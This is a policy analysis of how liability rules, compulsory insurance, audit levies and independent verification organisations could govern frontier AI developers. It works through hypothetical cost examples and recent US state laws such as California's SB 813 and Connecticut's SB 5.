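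None of these payments can compensate for a harm that leaves no survivors. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds rest on the assumption that money can make up for harm afterwards. It calls for licences, tests before release and a legal power to stop dangerous work. Weil also accepts that the government must keep direct oversight of extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them accountable for false ones.

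### Strict liability without compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could make it easier to sue developers and let developers decide whether to buy insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, takes this approach in its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*.

The bill would make developers strictly liable, meaning that victims wouldn't have to prove that a developer was careless. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, if an AI model causes any of the following:

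- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury or illness in at least 500 people, in a single event or over 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss, and could then recover a share from the others. If Birch fine-tuned a model that Ash had published and the result caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue either company. Cedar, a third developer that had no part in the model, would owe nothing, whereas under shared residual liability it might have to pay. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt.

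The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developers have access to the evidence. This is a good reason for strict liability. But strict liability doesn't help victims collect more than the developer has, and a start-up with too few assets to pay a judgment would still have little reason to insure.

The bill may even prevent developers from buying liability insurance. To stop them from shifting liability to their customers, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to compensate or defend a frontier developer for liability under the act, which is what a liability insurer promises to do. The drafters surely didn't mean to ban insurance, but a state that adopts the bill should add an exception for it.

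Compulsory insurance would work better with strict liability than with negligence. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with the normal practice in its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry would have a reason to keep that practice from improving too much, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer was negligent, so it gains from any safety measure that costs less than the claims it prevents.

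### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

The European Parliament has called for compulsory insurance twice. In 2017, it suggested a scheme for robots, similar to car insurance. In October 2020, it voted 626 to 25 for a detailed proposal that would have made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance.

The mandate was broad, but its limits were low. An operator would have owed up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for damage to property. Everyone harmed by a single failure would have had to share those sums, so the families of 100 people killed in one accident would have received at most €20,000 each. The mandate was written before ChatGPT and intended for products such as self-driving vehicles.

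The European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, left both strict liability and compulsory insurance out of its draft AI Liability Directive of September 2022. The draft would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss, and the Commission promised to reconsider insurance at a review some years later. That review will not happen, because the Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 after concluding that the Parliament and national governments were unlikely to agree on it.

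The EU has updated its strict liability rules for defective products to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and have no general insurance requirement.

### Insurance in American law

Some American rules already require insurance for particular uses of AI. California makes companies that test self-driving cars on public roads show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

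In Congress, proposals for frontier developers have focused on liability and oversight. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026) describes as holding developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers knew of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, which relies on safety plans, testing and registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

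More liability would probably increase demand for insurance among companies with assets to protect, but the smallest developers could still choose not to buy it. Weil suggests adding an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, whose audits and licensed IVOs would give insurers a starting point.

### Would the insurer have a veto?

If developers can't operate without insurance and only one insurer sells it, that insurer can shut a developer down. A government agency that did this would usually have to justify its decision in court, but an insurer can simply decline to renew a policy.

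Weil accepts that insurance would sometimes make a company slow down or change direction, and sees this as the purpose. That is a good defense of the requirement when an insurer refuses coverage because the developer is dangerous. But insurers also withdraw for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as heavy losses from hurricanes. The law could require the insurer to publish its standards, cover any developer that meets them, and let a rejected developer appeal to a regulator.

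Another option is to copy the space launch rule, which requires a company to buy only as much cover as is available at a reasonable cost. A similar rule for AI would keep developers in business, but it might also reduce a $2 billion requirement to $500 million or less, and developers would then have no reason to form a mutual insurer.

A mutual could also be too reluctant to refuse cover. If Cedar paid half the premiums and held half the votes, the other members would find it hard to turn Cedar away. Equal votes, or an independent board, would reduce the problem.

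### Could rivals use a mutual to collude?

Members of a mutual would learn about one another's accidents, safety measures and perhaps release plans. They could agree to delay products or set standards that a new competitor couldn't afford. Antitrust law restricts such agreements. Hawley has rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from it and said he opposed "them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

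Shipping companies have shared insurers for about 170 years. Their mutuals, known as protection and indemnity clubs, cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But fixing prices through a shared insurer would be hard for thousands of shipowners and easy for five AI developers. American nuclear operators are also few, but many sell electricity in separate regions, so they have less to gain from a rival's secrets than AI developers do.

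American insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law where states regulate them. The exemption covers the business of insurance, so a mutual's members couldn't safely rely on it to agree on when to release their models. The mutual should therefore employ its own inspectors and keep commercial information from its members. It could publish its safety standards so that outsiders could challenge any that seemed designed to exclude them.

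### Does a cap subsidise risk?

The nuclear industry's liability cap means someone else bears the cost of a very large accident. Economists' estimates of the cap's value to the industry range from less than $1 million to more than $20 million a year per reactor, depending mostly on how likely they think a severe accident is.

A cap could remove most of the incentive that liability gives an AI developer. Without a cap, a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the law capped the industry's liability at $16 billion and split it equally among ten developers, that developer's share would be $1.6 billion and its expected loss would fall to $1.6 million a year.

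Trout acknowledges the danger but thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because beyond a certain level of damage, more liability may not lead to more care. This could be true of a company that already takes every precaution it can think of, but it isn't true in the $1 trillion example, where the $200 million precaution is worth taking only if the developer has at least $400 billion at stake.

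Congress capped nuclear liability because companies would not build reactors without a cap. AI developers are already building frontier models without one. Insurers need to know the most they could lose, but the policy limit sets that amount, so the developer can remain liable for everything above it.

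## Attaching a levy or insurance to an audit duty

A government that wants outside audits of frontier developers could use a levy or insurance to replace the audit, pay for it or back it up. Lawmakers have mostly either required an audit or left it voluntary. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) reviews AI audit bills in California, Illinois and Congress. None of the bills it describes lets a developer pay a levy instead of being audited, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. A pay-or-comply levy for AI audits is still hypothetical in these places, so the best way to judge one is to work through an example.

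### Five designs

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar each suspect a fault in their latest model. As before, an audit costs them $20 million, $80 million and $400 million respectively, including the cost of delay. Fixing the faults would cost another $5 million, $30 million and $300 million. Left alone, the faults would cause $100 million of expected harm at Ash, $100 million at Birch and $1 billion at Cedar.

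The government could choose any of these designs:

1. Levy instead of an audit: a developer can pay $100 million and skip the audit.
2. Audit with a repair charge: everyone has an audit, and a developer pays $100 million for each finding it doesn't fix.
3. Audit from a common fund: every developer pays into a fund, which chooses and pays the auditors.
4. Insurance instead of an audit: a developer can skip the audit if it buys a $2 billion policy, at a premium of 8%, or $160 million a year.
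5. Insurance on top of an audit: everyone must have both.

The table assumes that auditors find every fault and that an audited company must fix what they find, unless it can pay the repair charge. The costs leave out levies and premiums.

| Design | Audited | Faults fixed | Cost of audits and repairs | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy instead of an audit | Ash | Ash | $25 million | $1.1 billion |
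| Audit with a repair charge | All three | Ash and Birch | $535 million | $1 billion |
| Audit from a common fund | All three | All three | $835 million | None |
| Insurance instead of an audit | Ash and Birch | Ash and Birch | $135 million | $1 billion |
| Insurance on top of an audit | All three | All three | $835 million | None |

#### Levy instead of an audit

Birch pays the levy because the audit and repair would cost it $110 million. On these figures that is reasonable, since they would prevent only $100 million of harm. Cedar's payment is the costly one because, although it saves Cedar $600 million, it leaves $1 billion of expected harm that would have cost $700 million to prevent.

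The public learns about Ash's model. If the regulator publishes the names, the public also learns that the other two developers paid. Any developer with enough money can avoid the audit. Setting the levy at the wrong amount is a serious mistake and hard to notice. Cedar would pay any levy below $700 million, but a regulator that doesn't know about the fault can't work out that figure.

#### Audit with a repair charge

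Under this design every company is audited, but Cedar pays $100 million instead of making a $300 million repair. The companies spend $535 million to prevent $200 million of harm, and on those figures this looks like the worst of the five designs. However, the regulator now knows about Cedar's fault and can raise the charge for that finding to $1 billion, at which point Cedar will make the repair because it is less expensive than the charge.

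Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A repair charge could be one, but it would need an exception for the worst findings, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

The charge also gives developers a reason to argue about what counts as a finding. An auditor who combined three findings into one would save the client up to $200 million.

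#### Audit from a common fund

Suppose the audits themselves cost $10 million for Ash, $40 million for Birch and $50 million for Cedar, and the rest of each company's cost comes from delay. The fund must raise $100 million. If it charges every company the same share of revenue, about 0.18%, Ash pays $1.8 million, Birch $8.9 million and Cedar $89.3 million.

No developer can pay to avoid the audit. Cedar still loses $350 million from the delay, so it might try to limit what the auditors see. The law would have to keep its model off the market until the auditors had finished. The public learns about all three faults from auditors the developers didn't choose.

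Setting the wrong price does the least harm under this design. If the charge is too low, the fund runs short and the regulator has to raise the charge. If it is too high, the fund can return the surplus. A shortage could make audits shallower or slower, but Cedar would still have to undergo every one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve those companies without proper scrutiny. It suggests several other sources of money, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy, but says there is too little evidence to recommend one.

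Some evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. A fund for AI audits should probably copy the random checks as well.

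#### Insurance instead of an audit

Ash and Birch choose the audit because it is cheaper than the $160 million premium. Cedar saves $540 million by buying insurance.

Whether the insurer makes Cedar fix its fault depends on what kind of harm the fault could cause. If the fault has a 50% chance of causing a $2 billion loss, the insurer expects to pay $1 billion. An insurer that discovered this would charge more than $1 billion, and Cedar would choose the audit. If the fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is the same, but the policy limit means the insurer expects to pay only $2 million, so it has little reason to look for the fault.

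The public learns only that an insurer sold Cedar a policy, unless the law makes the insurer publish its assessment. If the premium is too high, more companies have the audit, which does little damage. If it is too low, a dangerous model goes unaudited, and nobody may notice the mistake for decades.

#### Insurance on top of an audit

The insurer is useful here mainly as a second check for problems the auditor missed. An insurer with enough at stake might send its own engineers, but it might also rely on the audit report alone. If it had to publish its assessment, the public could compare it with the auditor's.

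Ash must still be audited if the premium is wrong, but a wrong premium can make the insurance requirement too expensive. A $2 billion policy would cost Ash eight times as much as its audit. A $200 million policy at the same rate would cost $16 million, which is easier to justify for a company of Ash's size. If insurers refused to sell enough cover, the law could accept a smaller policy, and the audit would still protect the public.

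### What a payment can't buy

When a builder pays a fee instead of providing a required parking space, the city can use the money to build one elsewhere, but a regulator can't use Cedar's levy to find out what Cedar's model can do unless Cedar gives someone access. Brundage and colleagues argue that a proper audit needs non-public information, including the model's internals, details of its training, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

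The company with the most to hide therefore gains the most by paying. In the example, paying the levy saves Birch $10 million and Cedar $600 million. The regulator collects $200 million from them but learns nothing about either fault, so it can't warn other developers whose models might have the same problem.

One possible reply is that a published decision to pay instead of being audited is a warning. If customers and investors assume the worst about companies that pay, safe companies will have the audit to avoid suspicion, which will make paying look even worse.

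If Birch's model had no fault, the audit would cost only $80 million and Birch would choose it over the $100 million levy. Anyone who knew those costs could therefore conclude from Birch's payment of the levy that it expected a bad finding.

Cedar's payment of the levy is not a warning sign of the fault in its model, because the audit alone costs $400 million and Cedar would pay the levy even if the model were perfectly safe. Cedar is also the company whose fault could do the most harm.

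Suspicion could still change Cedar's decision only if Cedar expected to lose more than $600 million in business, or 1.2% of its revenue, by paying. That isn't impossible, but customers may not react strongly to a danger that falls mainly on other people. A bank that uses Cedar's model to answer emails loses little if someone else uses the model to attack a power grid.

Even a clear warning doesn't show what is wrong with the model. A regulator could investigate every company that pays, but it would need access to each model, and the investigation would then be an audit. The warning also depends on companies knowing about the faults in their models. A developer that pays just to save time may have a dangerous model without suspecting it.

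### When there aren't enough auditors

A payment option is easier to defend if a developer wants an audit but can't find a qualified auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations assessing frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees, Apollo Research has about 15 to 20, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

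California business groups have gone further, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill to regulate auditors, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But the shortage is more believable because Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, also see one.

Suppose auditors can examine only two of the three developers this year. A strict duty would keep the third company's model off the market even though the company had done nothing wrong. A levy would avoid this, but it would let the companies decide which of them goes without an audit, and Cedar would be the first to pay the levy instead. If the other two were audited, $1 billion of expected harm would remain.

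The regulator could instead send the auditors to Cedar and Birch and charge Ash for waiting. Only $100 million of expected harm would remain, and the money could help train more auditors. Developers would then be paying for a delay, and the regulator would decide which of them could have one.

The shortage also depends on how thorough the audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for all frontier developers and want the leading companies to move soon to the second, at which auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company.

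They think auditors could probably provide the lower levels of audit for most developers but couldn't immediately provide the highest level for all of them. The shortage is therefore a reason to let a company pay when it can't get the most thorough audit, but not a good reason to let it skip outside scrutiny completely. Engine makers can pay in a similar way when a new limit proves too difficult to meet.

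### Insurers as verifiers

Under most IVO proposals, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. Weil argues that this repeats the mistake behind the failed credit ratings of the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop around for a rating agency, so agencies were under pressure to rate generously. An IVO that depends on repeat business faces the same pressure.

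A government could take away the licence of any IVO that was too lenient. Weil replies that the government would need experts able to challenge the IVO's technical judgements. If it could hire and protect those experts, it would have less reason to use private verifiers.

Weil would have an insurer verify instead. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent firm, but it would have to pay if they missed something. It could also charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, which would give the developer a reason to be open. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay its claims.

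Weil draws on several older industries, including electrical testing. In 1894, fire insurers backed an electrical testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want an honest test. But an AI catastrophe could hurt millions of people who had never bought anything from the developer.

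Car safety ratings are a closer comparison. American car insurers fund a crash-test institute that also rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The pedestrian doesn't choose the car, but the driver's insurer pays for the injury. Insurers also built the inspection systems for steam boilers and other pressure vessels, and they have long made aircraft cover depend on the plane's condition and the pilot's qualifications.

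These examples show that insurers can inspect dangerous new technologies well, but fires, car crashes and boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes.

Weil accepts that insurance isn't enough for extreme, very unlikely catastrophes. Insurers couldn't pay for the whole loss, so they would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore keep government oversight as well.

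The insurer might even face the same pressure as an IVO to be lenient. In the $1 trillion case, it expects to pay only $2 million a year in claims but collects $160 million in premiums from Cedar. If a strict inspection sent Cedar to a rival, the insurer would lose far more in premiums than it saved in claims. It would behave very differently if it expected $100 million a year in claims. Weil's proposal therefore looks strongest for accidents that are fairly likely and small enough for an insurer to cover.

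### The case for competing verifiers

Unlike insurers, independent verification organizations (IVOs) don't have a policy limit, so they can give as much attention to a $1 trillion danger as to a $2 billion one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed case for private verifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom at the time.

In Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each of which publishes safety standards. A developer can choose to join one and be audited every year. In return, it is protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. It loses that protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it remains liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing.

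Ball compares AI to the phone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because its service has so many uses that it can't reasonably be held responsible for all of them. The comparison is weaker for a model that gives someone expert help with a weapon, because a phone line only carries instructions that someone else supplies.

Competition between bodies is meant to keep standards up to date. One body might specialise in models that anyone can download, while another might use AI to write new tests. Developers could move to a body with cheaper or better methods.

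To stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, Ball would make all of a verifier's clients share the consequences of its failure. Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, both join a lax verifier, and Birch's model then causes a disaster. The commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and Ash would lose its legal protection too. Ash therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with a poor reputation.

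This is a clever answer to the rating-agency problem, but it may be difficult to use in such a small industry. If there were only two or three verifiers, revoking one licence could remove protection from half of the frontier developers at once. The commission might therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, and the developers would know that.

Ball also has a historical objection to relying on liability and insurance. In the 1980s, American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get affordable insurance, or any at all, because nobody could predict what courts would award. The same could happen to AI developers, and if verifiers stopped selling policies, their inspections would stop too.

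Fathom argues for independent verification organisations (IVOs) on the grounds that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write fixed tests. It says lawmakers should instead set one public standard, let IVOs compete on how to apply it, and revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. Fathom has an interest in the outcome. In 2025, it told California lawmakers that it was one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier under a bill it was sponsoring.

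### Professional firms and government inspectors

A large accounting firm has less reason than a smaller IVO to fear losing one client. If Cedar took its $50 million contract elsewhere, a firm with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.25% of it, while an IVO with $200 million would lose 25%. The accounting firm would also risk its reputation with thousands of other clients if it approved a dangerous model.

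Professional auditors have long experience of checking whether a company followed its own procedures and kept proper records, but they would have to hire specialists to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Their record on independence is also imperfect, so Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

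A government could also do the audits itself. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that governments usually license private assessors when there are too many companies for officials to examine. Khan counts only about five frontier labs, so government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. They could also compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, which most private auditors can't see.

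Khan estimates that an early draft of the federal bill implied about $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Running tests is fairly cheap, but hiring would be difficult because the centre would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. It would also need secure computers for classified work. Many of the experts would come from the companies they were inspecting, so the centre would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

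An inspector also needs enough time and authority. Under a plan OpenAI published in June 2026, the centre would test the most capable models before release but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan suggests extending the deadline instead.

### California's SB 813

California's lawmakers considered protecting certified companies from lawsuits, then dropped the idea. Under the original bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers. Anyone sued for injury or property damage caused by an AI model could have defended themselves by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless they had engaged in intentional misconduct.

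The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, and that certifiers might lower their standards to win business. The certifiers would also have audited their own independence.

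The shield would have undermined compulsory insurance as well, because an insurer has little reason to inspect a developer that victims can't sue.

The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which victims could challenge with evidence. The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, includes neither. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company can cite the audit in its defence, but the court decides how much weight to give it.

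SB 813 doesn't require any developer to have an audit. It requires a state agency to set criteria for IVOs. IVOs can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Weil's objection still applies because a company can reward a lenient IVO by hiring it again.

Under a companion law, AB 1405, nobody in California may sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029 without registering with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company during the previous 12 months.

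California may go further. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Mondaq reports that the order brings the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. In November, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

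### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's AI law, SB 5, creates a pilot with a more limited reward for voluntary verification. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law in May 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, and the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs.

According to an analysis the legislature's analysts wrote in April, before the bill became law, each independent verification organization (IVO) must state which risks it will assess, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure success (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A developer sued for injury or property damage can use its verification as evidence, but only for the risks the IVO was approved to assess. Verification does not help the developer in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency.

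The developer can't use the evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO in an important way or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition works a little like a repair charge, because a developer that ignores a finding loses something of value. How much it loses depends on how likely it is to face a lawsuit and how much weight courts give the verification.

That is unlikely to justify a $400 million audit for Cedar. The pilot will probably appeal most to companies like Ash, which can get an audit cheaply and may need to reassure customers. If so, it could show whether IVOs do careful work, but not whether a voluntary scheme can attract the most important developers.

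The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after the pilot starts. By then it should know how many companies have joined, but it will probably have seen too few accidents to judge whether verification makes models safer.
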